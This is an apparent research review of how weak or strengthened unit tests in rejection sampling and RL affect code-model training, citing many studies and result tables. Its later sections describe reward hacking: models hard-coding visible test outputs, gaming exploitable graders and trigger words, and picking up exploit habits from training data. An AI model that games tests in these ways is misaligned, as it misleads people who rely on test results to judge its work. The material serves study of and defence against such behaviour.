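Re-testing shows how many wrong programs a filter accepts, but only a training experiment can show whether training on them harms the model. The ideal experiment would have a model write programs for a fixed set of problems, filter them once with a weak suite and once with a strong one, and fine-tune a copy of the model on each filtered set. It would then grade both copies with tests stronger than either filter. None of the experiments below does all of this. Some vary the filter but take the programs from a stronger model, while others use the model's own programs but don't compare a weak suite with a strong one.

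### Richer tests and more tests

Gureja and colleagues varied the tests most systematically. They fine-tuned Command 7B, a base model from Cohere, on synthetic problems and programs written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that also wrote the tests in most of the experiments. Each training set normally had 70,000 filtered synthetic programs, 70,000 programs from public contest datasets and a small share of examples unrelated to code. They fine-tuned the model on each set with three random seeds and averaged the pass@1 scores (the percentage of problems solved in one attempt) over six benchmarks.

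They compared three ways of asking a model for tests:

- For minimal suites, the model read only the problem and wrote at least three tests, at least two of them with non-trivial inputs.
- For structured suites, it also read a candidate program and the minimal tests, and aimed for eight tests that included edge cases and error handling.
- For contrastive suites, it read several candidate programs and wrote tests meant to make them fail.

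Programs had to pass every test. The model trained with structured suites scored about 3 points higher than the one trained with minimal suites. The model trained with contrastive suites scored another point higher, which put it 7 points above the base model. A separate language model compared the suites for 100 problems. It rated the structured suite more challenging than the minimal one for 92 of them, but the contrastive suite more challenging than the structured one for only 64, which fits the smaller second gain.

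These 3 points are the most direct evidence that a weak filter makes the trained model worse. However, the structured prompt asked for more tests as well as better ones, and the arms may not have contained the same problems.

To isolate the effect of test count, the researchers kept the prompt the same and filtered with one, two, three or four tests. Adding a second test raised the score by 3 points, but adding more lowered it. Extra tests can't let more wrong programs through, so the decline probably comes from the correct programs they rejected and the disproportionate loss of hard problems mentioned earlier. The researchers measured that loss using difficulty ratings from Command A, another Cohere model.

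Eight structured tests helped while four ordinary ones did harm, possibly because the model could read a candidate program while writing the structured tests. Seeing the program would make it easier to get function names and expected outputs right, but the model could also copy the program's mistakes into the expected outputs.

Using tests from three different models instead of one raised the score by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, but lowered it by 1 point in Python and 0.1 in JavaScript. There is no obvious reason why more varied tests should help in some languages and hurt in others, so a one-point difference in a single language may well be noise.

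### Tests that were correct but incomplete

Gureja and colleagues also had programmers review the minimal suites for 300 Python programs, 200 that the suites had accepted and 100 that they had rejected. Junior programmers judged the tests and wrote additional ones, and two senior programmers then corrected and extended their work. Excluding 27 cases in which the reviewers were unsure, 53.6% of the synthetic tests were correct but incomplete, and only 21% were correct and complete. The main problem was therefore missing tests, which let wrong programs through, rather than wrong expected outputs.

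But the suites also rejected many good programs. Of the programs that failed the synthetic tests, 49% passed the junior programmers' tests. The researchers measured how well the verdicts of different tests agreed using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.07 between the synthetic tests and the experts' tests, compared with 0.77 between the junior and senior programmers' tests.

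If the 49% and the 0.07 describe the same 300 programs, about 57% of the accepted programs passed the experts' tests, hardly more than the 49% of rejected programs that did. About 43% of the accepted programs would then be wrong. This rough estimate may be too high, because the experts tested error handling that some of the problems may not have asked for.

When tests reject this many good programs, a lower pass threshold can recover some of them. Gureja and colleagues tried thresholds from 10% to 100% of the tests, and 60% to 80% worked best for most languages. The benefit depended on the test suite. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark with 633 problems across four languages, lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% raised the score by 1 point with structured suites and by less with contrastive ones, but reduced it by half a point with minimal suites.

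This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a lower threshold helps only if wrong programs tend to fail many of the tests. But the differences are small, since 1 point on LBPP is about six problems. With a suite of three tests, a 70% threshold also still requires a program to pass all three, because two out of three is only 67%. If many minimal suites had only three tests, the half-point loss may be mostly noise.

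The researchers also tried replacing the tests with a language model that was given several programs for a problem and selected one as correct. Training on programs selected by either GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked about as well as training on programs filtered with structured suites, although only about a third of the selected data overlapped. Quite different selections can therefore produce similarly good models, so a higher score does not prove that the training set had fewer wrong programs.

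### Better results from programs that failed the tests

In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence against strict filtering. They used 445,618 solutions that DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, had written for CodeContests problems. They ran the solutions on at most 50 tests per problem, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on all the solutions, on those that passed, or on an equal number that failed.

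| Training set | Solutions | LiveCodeBench score | CodeContests score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Solutions that passed | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Solutions that failed | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

On LiveCodeBench, training on failed solutions beat training on passing ones by 5.3 points, or about 15 of the 279 problems. The researchers averaged each LiveCodeBench score over 64 runs, so random variation in the model's answers is unlikely to explain the gap. On CodeContests, the two models scored practically the same. Some of the passing solutions were probably wrong, but that can't explain the result, because the failed solutions should contain far more errors.

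Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions were for harder problems, and they suggest that a model can learn from a strong teacher's failed attempts at such problems. The examples also contained R1's reasoning, not just the final program. The student model learns from the whole solution, which may identify the right algorithm and explain it well but fail because of one wrong line.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) also found no benefit from a test filter. They started with 45,000 questions and answers and had GPT-4o-mini write a unit test for each answer that contained Python code. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 16,000 examples from the filtered set or 16,000 drawn at random from the unfiltered set.

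| Benchmark | Filtered with generated tests | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 36.0 | 38.5 |
| CodeElo | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| CodeForces | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The random sample did better than the filtered one on all three contest benchmarks. But the filter was weak. It used one test per program, written by a small model, and did not apply to answers without Python code. The experiment therefore shows that filtering with weak generated tests may be no better than not filtering, but it provides little evidence about strong tests.

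Guha and colleagues obtained mixed results with an earlier dataset in which they had checked code with unit tests and mathematics by comparing answers. A 7B model scored 21.8 on code after training on the checked data and 24.2 after training on the unchecked data. A 32B model did better with the checked data, scoring 45.8 compared with 43.8. They suggest that checking may hurt small models and help large ones, but two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

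In their main experiments they also tried many ways of filtering answers, such as keeping the longest ones or asking a language model to check them. None clearly beat using all the answers, so they dropped answer filtering. Selecting questions helped more. For code, the best method was to keep the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated as hardest.

### How a strict filter changes the mix of problems

A strict filter removes wrong programs, most of which are attempts at hard problems, so the training set it leaves is both more correct and easier. If two experimental arms differ in both respects, comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of correctness.

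Suppose half of a model's samples come from easy problems, where 90% are correct, and half come from hard problems, where 10% are correct. A weak test suite accepts 98% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. A strict suite accepts 90% of correct programs and 2% of wrong ones. A perfect suite accepts all correct programs and no wrong ones.

| Filter | Wrong share of the kept programs | Share of the kept programs from hard problems |
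|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Weak suite | 23% | 29% |
| Strict suite | 2% | 12% |
| Perfect suite | 0% | 10% |

Even a perfect test suite leaves few programs for hard problems, because the model rarely solves them. If a developer trains on the same number of programs whether the suite is weak or strict, the training set filtered by the strict suite will have many more easy problems and fewer hard ones. The model trained on that set could therefore score lower, even though far more of its examples are correct.

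Gureja and colleagues compared two training sets to measure how much the mix of problem difficulty matters. One had 40% hard, 40% medium and 20% easy problems, and the other had 20% hard, 40% medium and 40% easy. To find enough programs, they kept any that passed at least 60% of its tests. The model trained on the harder set scored 6 points higher, twice the gain from replacing minimal test suites with structured ones. The harder set may also have contained more errors, since wrong programs are more common for hard problems and the threshold was low.

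This makes both unfavourable results for filtering easier to understand. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, the filter removed two thirds of the solutions, and the remaining ones were disproportionately for easier problems. Guha and colleagues do not report the difficulty of the problems their test filter kept, but their success in selecting hard questions suggests that difficulty could matter there too.

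The same effect could make the benefit of structured suites look smaller than it is. If structured suites removed more hard problems than minimal ones did, the 3-point gain already includes the harm from losing those problems.

A developer could keep the mix of problems constant by taking the same number of accepted programs from each one. For hard problems, this would require many more samples, and much stricter tests to limit the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Strong tests are therefore most valuable to a developer who wants to keep the hard problems.

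### Passing and failing programs for the same problems

Gureja and colleagues removed the confound by comparing programs for the same 41,000 problems, each with a "formally correct" and a "formally incorrect" program. Training on the correct programs gave a score 3 points higher than training on the incorrect ones. So correctness matters when the problems are the same, at least for a model that learns from a stronger one.

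The labels are approximate, since the "correct" programs passed 85% of their tests on average and the "incorrect" ones passed 5%. Most of the incorrect programs must have been badly broken, whereas a false positive passes every test in the filter and may fail only in a corner case. The experiment therefore shows the effect of replacing good programs with bad ones, which is probably greater than the effect of replacing them with nearly correct ones.

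Replacing mostly broken programs with mostly correct ones added 3 points, and so did replacing minimal suites with structured ones, even though the minimal suites must already have accepted many correct programs. The experiments used different numbers of programs and different problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that removing false positives may not account for the whole gain from structured suites. Programs that pass tests of edge cases and error handling may also be more thorough in general, and the mix of problems may have changed in a way that helped.

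He and colleagues, who developed HardTestGen, made a similar comparison with a model's own programs. They had Qwen3-4B make five attempts at each problem and sorted the attempts with the HardTestGen tests. They chose 4,989 problems with at least one passing and one failing program, then fine-tuned the model on one attempt per problem, always choosing a correct one, always choosing a wrong one or choosing at random. They graded the fine-tuned models on their C++ programs for 105 LiveCodeBench problems. Pass@10 is the percentage of problems for which at least one of ten attempts passes.

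| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 38.48 | 56.19 |
| Correct programs | 36.00 | 60.00 |
| Wrong programs | 34.00 | 54.92 |
| Random programs | 32.75 | 57.14 |

He and colleagues conclude that rejection sampling needs a good verifier, but the pass@1 scores are too imprecise to support this. With 105 problems, the 2-point difference between the models trained on correct and wrong programs is about two problems. The standard error of a single score near 36% can be as large as 4.7 points. Comparing models on the same problems removes some of this uncertainty, but each arm has only one reported score, so it isn't clear how much repeating the training would change the results.

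The random arm scored lowest of the three, although it contained a mixture of correct and wrong programs and should fall between the other two if correctness is what matters. Either chance can shift a score by at least a point or two, or something other than correctness affected the results. The pass@10 results are a little more encouraging but still only suggestive: the arms come out in the expected order, with a gap of about five problems between correct and wrong programs.

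No arm used a weak suite as its filter. All three relied on the HardTestGen tests, so the experiment compares the extremes and one mixture, not the programs that a weaker suite would accept. He et al. did compare weaker and stronger suites directly, but with reinforcement learning. If the harm grew in proportion to the wrong share, a weak filter with a wrong share of 20% would lower pass@1 by 0.4 points compared with a perfect filter. That is less than half a problem out of 105, which is too small for a test of this size to detect.

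Both comparisons also leave out problems for which the model produced only passing or only failing programs. Gureja and colleagues note that pairs of passing and failing programs are difficult to obtain for harder problems, where weak tests let through the largest share of errors.

### A model's own programs and a stronger model's programs

Only two of the five studies trained a model on its own programs. The other three used distillation, in which a model learns from the output of another, usually stronger, model.

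| Study | Wrote the programs | Trained on them | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gureja and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Command 7B | Different tests and thresholds |
| Ahmad and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Passing, failing and all solutions |
| Guha and colleagues | A teacher model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | One generated test or no filter |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Correct, wrong and random programs |
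| Singh and colleagues | PaLM 2 | PaLM 2 | Successive rounds with the same tests |

Whether the programs come from a teacher or from the model itself matters because a teacher's programs can be useful without any filter. They contain methods that the student doesn't know or seldom uses, and even a wrong program may demonstrate some of them. In self-training, the model could already write every program in the training set, so the new information comes from the filter, which selects the programs the model should write more often.

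Fine-tuning on a program y changes the model in the direction that increases log p(y | x). If the programs are unfiltered samples from the model's own probabilities, these changes cancel out on average, because the average of ∇ log p(y | x) over such samples is zero. A filter that accepted everything would therefore produce no average change at the start of training. With a filter that rejects some programs, the average change follows the average of r(x, y) ∇ log p(y | x), where r is again the pass-or-fail result, and the model moves towards whatever programs pass the tests.

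Guha and colleagues' finding that developers can skip filtering answers therefore does not apply to self-training. The harm that Gureja and colleagues measured may also differ in size there. A student model can lose a few points from training on wrong programs and still score much higher than before because of everything else it learned from the teacher, while a self-trained model has less to offset the loss.

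By the same reasoning, fine-tuning on the random programs in the experiment by He and colleagues should have left the model's pass@1 about the same, because those programs were close to unfiltered samples. Instead, it fell by almost 6 points. The selection of problems and the sampling settings would make the cancellation inexact, but much of the fall may still come from the fine-tuning procedure or from chance. The same could be true of the smaller falls in the other two arms.

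Singh and colleagues found that the smaller PaLM 2-S learned more from the larger PaLM 2-L's solutions to mathematics problems than from its own. They attribute this mainly to the larger model having solved more of the problems, so the range of problems in the training set mattered even here.

### ReST-EM from round to round

ReST-EM is an older example of self-training over several rounds, with the same tests in each. On the introductory APPS problems, it improved test scores by 5.6 percentage points for PaLM 2-S* (a version for code) and 6.4 points for the larger PaLM 2-L. Rounds after the first lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval, which the researchers used to check whether the improvement carried over to other problems.

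Meanwhile, the score on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of problems. On mathematics, where they had about three times as many training problems, PaLM 2-L's test score still rose from 41% in the second round to 41.9% in the third.

Weak tests could produce the same pattern. The training half of APPS has far fewer tests per problem than the test half, and its tests both select the programs and measure the training score. If more wrong programs passed these tests each round, the training score would rise. The test half's tests would reject more of such programs than the training half's do, so the test score could stall or fall.

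The scores alone can't distinguish this explanation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises correct programs and becomes worse at new problems. Re-testing the accepted programs from each round on an augmented test suite would help, because the share of wrong programs should rise only if the weak-test explanation is right. Singh and colleagues report no such check. In 2023, the more important result was the model's gains from the first round, which show that self-training can work well despite weak tests.

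### Benchmarks with the same weakness

The benchmarks used to evaluate the trained models also rely on tests, and some of these are as weak as those used to filter training data. Gureja and colleagues used a cleaned-up set of MBPP problems but graded the programs with the original tests, not the added ones. A model that had learned to delete every occurrence of a character in the `remove_Occ` task would receive full marks. They also used HumanEval, as did Singh and colleagues, and it has a milder form of the same problem. LiveCodeBench's tests are stronger, but LeetCode still found errors in many programs that passed them.

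A benchmark that accepts partial solutions can hide the harm from a weak filter. Suppose that one model writes 600 correct programs for 1,000 problems, plus 40 partial solutions that the benchmark accepts. Another model, trained with a weaker filter, writes 570 correct programs and 80 accepted partial solutions. The models score 64% and 65%, so the second appears slightly better even though it solves 30 fewer problems. Comparisons between filters are most vulnerable to this error when the benchmark's tests miss the same corner cases as the training tests.

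Hard-coding would be easier to notice, because a model that hard-coded answers to new problems without seeing the benchmark's tests would usually fail. But a habit of ignoring corner cases or writing slow programs could spread without lowering the score.

None of the five studies graded its models on both an original test suite and an augmented one. With HumanEval and HumanEval+, for example, a researcher could measure how many of the programs that pass HumanEval fail HumanEval+, as a share, before and after fine-tuning. If this share rose more after training with a weak filter than after training on the same problems with a strong one, the weak filter would be a likely cause, even if both models had the same score on HumanEval.

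## Reinforcement learning with weak and strengthened tests

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train a model twice, once with a weak test suite and once with a strong one, usually on the same problems and with the same settings. None of the fine-tuning studies made this comparison for a model trained on its own programs. The reinforcement learning results are only indirect evidence about training filters, because reinforcement learning uses test results differently.

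### What carries over to rejection sampling

Most of these experiments use GRPO or a close variant. The model writes a group of programs for a problem, and each program gets an advantage, (r − m) / s, where r is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more probable and programs with a negative one less probable. If three of eight programs pass, each of the three gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the other five about −0.77. A wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one. Rejection sampling also treats the two alike.

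Rejection sampling leaves rejected programs out of training, so they become less probable only as accepted programs become more probable, whereas GRPO directly lowers their probability, even when they are correct. In the SWE-Gym training runs by Zhang and colleagues, one task asked the model to make a function in the moto library return its results in pages. A hidden test required the same change to a second function that the issue never mentioned. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only that test. The one attempt that passed had changed both functions, and GRPO made the other seven in its group less probable. Rejection sampling would have trained on the passing patch and ignored the other 39. False negatives can therefore do more harm in reinforcement learning, and a new test suite that removes them may look more useful there than it would be as a filter.

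Problems where every sample passes have no effect in GRPO either, whereas rejection sampling trains on all of those programs, including any wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning often runs for hundreds of updates, which gives a model many more chances to find and repeat an error that the tests miss than two or three rounds of expert iteration would.

### Better tests for contest problems

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same set of about 5,000 problems, with TACO tests in one run, HardTestGen tests in the other, and everything else unchanged. They took the checkpoint with the best validation reward from the first 100 steps of each run and graded it on the 105 LiveCodeBench problems used in their fine-tuning experiment.

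| Tests used in training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 38.48 | 56.19 |
| TACO | 36.95 | 57.14 |
| HardTestGen | 39.42 | 64.76 |

The pass@1 gap between the trained models is 2.5 points, or between two and three problems, and the model trained with HardTestGen tests is only about one problem better than the original. The pass@10 gap is about eight problems, which is harder to attribute to chance, but each figure comes from a single run. It is also unclear which kind of test error mattered, because the TACO tests both accept more wrong programs and reject more correct ones than the HardTestGen tests do.

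False negatives are an even bigger complication in *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the tests in CodeContests. One agent wrote programs that generate inputs, and another wrote programs that check whether an input obeys the limits stated in the problem. Only 67% of the original dataset's generated tests passed this check. The researchers then trained a model based on Qwen2.5-32B, once with the old tests and once with the new ones. With the new tests, it scored 96.5% instead of 95.8% on easy LiveCodeBench problems, 81.2% instead of 78.6% on medium ones, and 34.0% instead of 32.9% on hard ones.

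Wang and colleagues ran both sets of tests on 1.72 million human submissions. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. He and colleagues found that CodeContests tests accept 86% to 90% of correct programs, but they used a selected set of problems and partly re-implemented tests. On the problems where the old tests rejected so many correct submissions, almost every attempt fails, so the model learns almost nothing from them. The new tests, along with special checking programs for problems with several right answers, make many of these problems usable again. That could explain the whole gain, even if false positives did no harm.

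The two runs may also have used different training problems. According to one passage in the paper, they used the same ones, but according to another, the run on the new dataset used a subset chosen for its accurate tests.

In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues generated new tests for TACO problems. Their best full suites caught about 96% of a collection of wrong programs written by models, while the original tests caught 89%. They trained four models of about seven billion parameters with each set of tests. All four scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench when trained with the new tests, by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

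Ye and colleagues also trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on KodCode, a synthetic dataset with weak tests. With 10,000 randomly chosen problems, the reward quickly rose to nearly 1. Most advantages were then close to zero, and the model hardly changed. They attribute this to false positives, but easy problems would have the same effect. They later filtered out easy problems and problems with too few tests in the same step, so we can't tell from the improvement that followed which explanation is right.

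This study graded its models on both HumanEval and HumanEval+, unlike the fine-tuning studies, so we can calculate how many of the programs that pass the original tests are wrong, both before and after training. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Wrong share of programs that passed HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 | 88.4 | 84.1 | 4.9% |
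| KodCode, random problems | 16.4 | 87.9 | 82.1 | 6.6% |
| KodCode, filtered problems | 17.5 | 88.3 | 83.6 | 5.3% |
| KodCode, filtered, with Themis tests | 19.4 | 89.0 | 84.8 | 4.7% |
| TACO, original tests | 18.7 | 88.6 | 84.4 | 4.7% |
| TACO, with Themis tests | 20.1 | 89.0 | 85.4 | 4.0% |

The wrong share is highest after training with the weakest tests and lowest after training with the strongest, as one would expect if training with weak tests made the model write more false positives. But the difference between the lowest share, 4.0%, and the highest, 6.6%, is about four programs out of 164. The wrong share on MBPP doesn't follow this pattern. It was 14.1% before training and 15.3% after training with either the random KodCode problems or the TACO problems and Themis tests.

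### Added tests against false positives in SWE-Gym

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of false positives more carefully. They added tests to the existing ones, trained on the same tasks in the same order, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

The researchers took the new tests from the counterexamples in their audit of SWE-Gym. They dropped any test that rejected the reference fix or any accepted patch they had not counted as a false positive. This left 493 tests on 143 of the 512 training tasks. The rule protects correct patches but also removes many useful tests. In one task from pydantic, a data validation library, only one of five tests remained, and it rejected only one of the task's five false positives.

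They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 80 steps and graded it on tasks from repositories outside the training set. The table gives the average pass@1 and standard deviation over the three runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 397 tasks | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 ± 2.1 | 53.5 ± 2.1 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 1.3 |
| Audited tasks with added tests | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 3.7 |

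The added tests made no detectable difference. The small lead on SWE-bench Pro comes from one run that scored 61.6%. The other two averaged about 55%, slightly below the runs without the added tests. The audit itself improved results by 2.4 and 2.7 points. It mainly removed and replaced tasks whose tests reject correct fixes, so this gain probably comes from fewer false negatives, although the two sets also contain different tasks.

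On the 143 tasks with added tests, the training reward was about 13 points lower. Stricter tests would lower the reward even if the model behaved as before, so Zhang and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from the runs that had not used them. The reward fell by about as much. In the two seeds they compared, the model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the model trained without them, so it had barely learned to avoid the errors that those tests catch.

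When the new tests were not used in training, re-grading showed that they rejected about 19% of the patches that the original tests had accepted on the 143 tasks, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. This is consistent with the model of repeated rounds, in which the ratio of wrong to correct programs stays the same if both always pass. But these runs were short. Each step used 16 tasks, so the code model saw each task only two or three times in 80 steps and had little opportunity to learn which faults that task's tests would miss.

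The held-out scores could not have shown a fall in false positives, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, 12 of them with wrong patches. If it then learns to write correct patches for six of those 12, it has 54 correct patches instead of 48, but its score is still 60. The score would rise only if the training also helped the model pass tasks it had been failing. Grading the patches with stronger tests, such as those of SWE-ABS, could reveal the increase in correct patches. The unchanged scores are therefore evidence that the new tests did not make the model pass more tasks, but they do not show whether its passing patches were correct more often.

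### The gain from stronger tests in Arctic-SWE

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, did find a gain. They started with 17,861 tasks from three collections of repository tasks, all of which had passed the usual check with the reference fix. An agent searched for plausible but wrong patches that passed the tests, and found one for 5,351 tasks (30%). They strengthened the tests for most of these tasks and trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

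After 200 steps, the model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified, while the other model scored no more than 55.5% in 350 steps. The first model led at every step where Liu and colleagues compared the two, but successive scores from one run are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of one to two points. If the variation was similar here, the 3.6-point gap between two single runs is suggestive but could be partly chance.

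In a separate run, the same 4B model still improved from 47.4% to 62.0% when trained with the original tests from R2E-Gym, one of the three collections.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why only one of them found a gain.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Training tasks | 512 | 4,889 |
| Tasks with stronger tests | 143 (28%) | All |
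| Errors that the new tests target | Regressions | Wrong patches that do not fix the issue |
| Steps | 80 | At least 350 with the original tests |
| Runs with each set of tests | Three | One |

The number of tasks with stronger tests probably matters. Zhang and colleagues sampled accepted patches from their training runs and found that 29% were false positives. The new tests caught a quarter of these, so they corrected only about 7% of the rewards for accepted patches. Just over half of the false positives were on tasks without any new tests. Liu and colleagues chose tasks where a wrong patch could pass the original tests, and they strengthened the tests for every task, so they probably corrected a larger share of the rewards.

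The kind of error the tests catch may also matter. The counterexamples from the SWE-Gym audit expose only regressions, whereas the Arctic-SWE tests reject patches that leave the reported bug unfixed. SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests check whether the bug is fixed, so a model that learns to fix bugs completely should pass more of them. A model that learns not to break neighbouring code scores higher only where the benchmark tests that code.

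Part of the gain may also come from a training rule. When all eight attempts at a task passed, Liu and colleagues removed the task from training for good. By step 250 they had removed 40.9% of the tasks in the run with the original tests, but only 29.0% in the run with the stronger ones. They interpret the difference as an estimate of how many tasks the first model had only appeared to master. If so, the weak tests not only rewarded wrong patches but also took away tasks from which the model could still have learned. Rejection sampling has no such rule unless a developer adds one. (Stronger tests that reject a few correct patches would also slow the removal of tasks.)

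Larger scale alone is no reason to favour one test suite over another, but a small effect has more time to build up in a longer run. The most likely explanations seem to be the number of corrected rewards and the kind of error. Nobody has yet varied these separately, for example by strengthening the tests for a random quarter of the Arctic-SWE tasks and then for all of them.

### Random errors and consistent errors

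Wrong rewards may only slow a model's learning if they are random, but may teach it mistakes if they are consistent. Rad and colleagues (2026) conclude that under random errors a model can still learn perfectly if α is greater than β, and that training collapses if α is smaller. Even a weak test suite normally meets the condition for learning. But a test suite's errors are not random, because a suite that misses a corner case accepts the same mistake every time.

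In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied consistent errors in the reward for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers knew every right answer, so they could add a chosen error to the reward and still measure the models' true accuracy.

| Error added to the reward | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at a moderate rate | Slower learning, similar final result |
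| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

The two words had different effects because each came with a different habit. The model opened with "Certainly" and then mostly reasoned correctly, but when it used "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output.

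The error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues compared a rule that accepted wrong answers near the right one on both sides with a rule that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided rule accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but gave worse results, apparently because it taught the models to guess too high or too low. The false-acceptance rate also changes as the model learns. With the two-sided rule, it rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, after which almost every answer earned the same reward and the model had little left to learn from.

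Rejection sampling could produce a similar drift without penalizing any answers. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers contain a word that guarantees acceptance, and that 20% of its other answers are right. If the model learns to use the word but gets no better at arithmetic, answers with the word make up 21% of the accepted answers in the first round, 57% in the second and 87% in the third. The drift would be smaller if the model also learned from its correct answers.

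Egashira and colleagues did not test code, which they name as a next step. Their near misses resemble partial solutions in code, since giving full reward to a program that ignores a corner case does not train the model to handle it. Likewise, a test suite with only small inputs errs in one direction, because it consistently accepts slow programs. In the KodCode run, the reward approached 1 and learning stalled, which looks like the plateau Egashira and colleagues reported if false positives were the main cause.

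A collapse seems less likely with ordinary unit tests. In the arithmetic task, one word earned the reward on every problem, whereas a program that deletes every occurrence of a character passes the `remove_Occ` tests but is useless for any other task. The closest equivalents to that word in code are tricks that work on many tasks, such as editing the tests, which a training filter can block. None of the code models discussed here collapsed, though training on random KodCode problems lowered the HumanEval+ score by 2 points, and training Qwen3-4B with TACO tests lowered its pass@1 by 1.5 points.

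In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to use the correct reward in some of the steps. When they used it in one step out of ten, models that would have levelled off mostly recovered, but preventing a collapse required it in every second step. In most cases the models kept the habit they had learned from the faulty reward but combined it with correct reasoning. If the same holds for code, a developer who can't run a large test suite on every program could still benefit from running it occasionally.

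## Whether models learn hard-coding from accepted examples

A model trained on a hard-coded program may memorise it and return the same stored answers when given the same problem again, which affects only that problem. It may instead learn a habit of hard-coding and copy the values from any tests shown with a new problem. This habit could affect any problem whose prompt includes tests, even if all the training examples for similar problems were correct.

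To detect whether a model has learned to hard-code, researchers have to give it new problems with some of the tests in the prompt, since otherwise it has no expected outputs to copy. They also need hidden tests and a way to tell hard-coding from ordinary mistakes. Several experiments come close, but they train on deliberately bad examples, on a stronger model's output or with reinforcement learning. None of them trains a model on its own programs after filtering them with weak tests.

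### Fine-tuning on deliberate exploits

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used a script to write hard-coded programs for MBPP problems. Each program was a function that returned the output expected by the problem's first test. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on these programs, with the problem and its first test in the prompt, then gave it MBPP problems it had not trained on, again with one visible test and two hidden ones.

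The model also hard-coded on the new problems, so fine-tuning alone can teach hard-coding, at least when every training example contains it. Wichers and colleagues counted a program as hard-coded if it passed the visible test and failed a hidden one, so their count includes some partial solutions. They also trained a model only on correct programs, which provides a baseline for partial solutions.

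The wording of the training prompt made a large difference. In some runs, the researchers used what they call inoculation prompting: they added an instruction to write code that works only on the given test, then removed it when they tested the model. The model hard-coded less on new problems and solved more of them than when it was trained without the instruction, presumably because it had learned to hard-code on request. With two of the four instructions, it did better than before training even though every example was hard-coded, probably because it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions. Instructions unrelated to hard-coding, such as one to avoid C#, worked much less well. Self-training prompts normally ask for a correct solution, so the model would not learn from them to hard-code only on request.

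Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) published a broader set of bad examples called School of Reward Hacks. Each prompt describes a grading method that can be exploited, and the response exploits it. One task is to write a thank-you note, which the grader scores by counting phrases like "grateful". Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on this data and measured hard-coding on new coding problems with a few visible tests. They used a judge model to check whether each program worked only for those tests.

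Tan and colleagues also tried an inoculation prompt, which described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Models trained with it kept gaming tasks like those in the training data but were much less likely to hard-code on the new coding problems. Gaming one kind of task therefore doesn't have to lead to hard-coding. However, at least one of the coding problems called for listing suspicious transactions in order of "risk score" without defining the score, so anyone writing an honest solution would have had to guess the order needed to pass the tests.

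A model can also learn how to exploit tests without becoming inclined to do it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 types not in the training data. When a prompt told them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35%. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited the tests in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%.

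A model might learn to hard-code even if every wrong program is removed from its training data. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner generated solutions with extra context in the prompt, then trained the model on correct solutions without that context. The model still became more likely to exploit tests. Half of the reasoning traces in the training examples mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, so the model may have learned from the reasoning. Self-training on only the final programs would prevent the model from learning this way.

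### The Countdown-Code experiments

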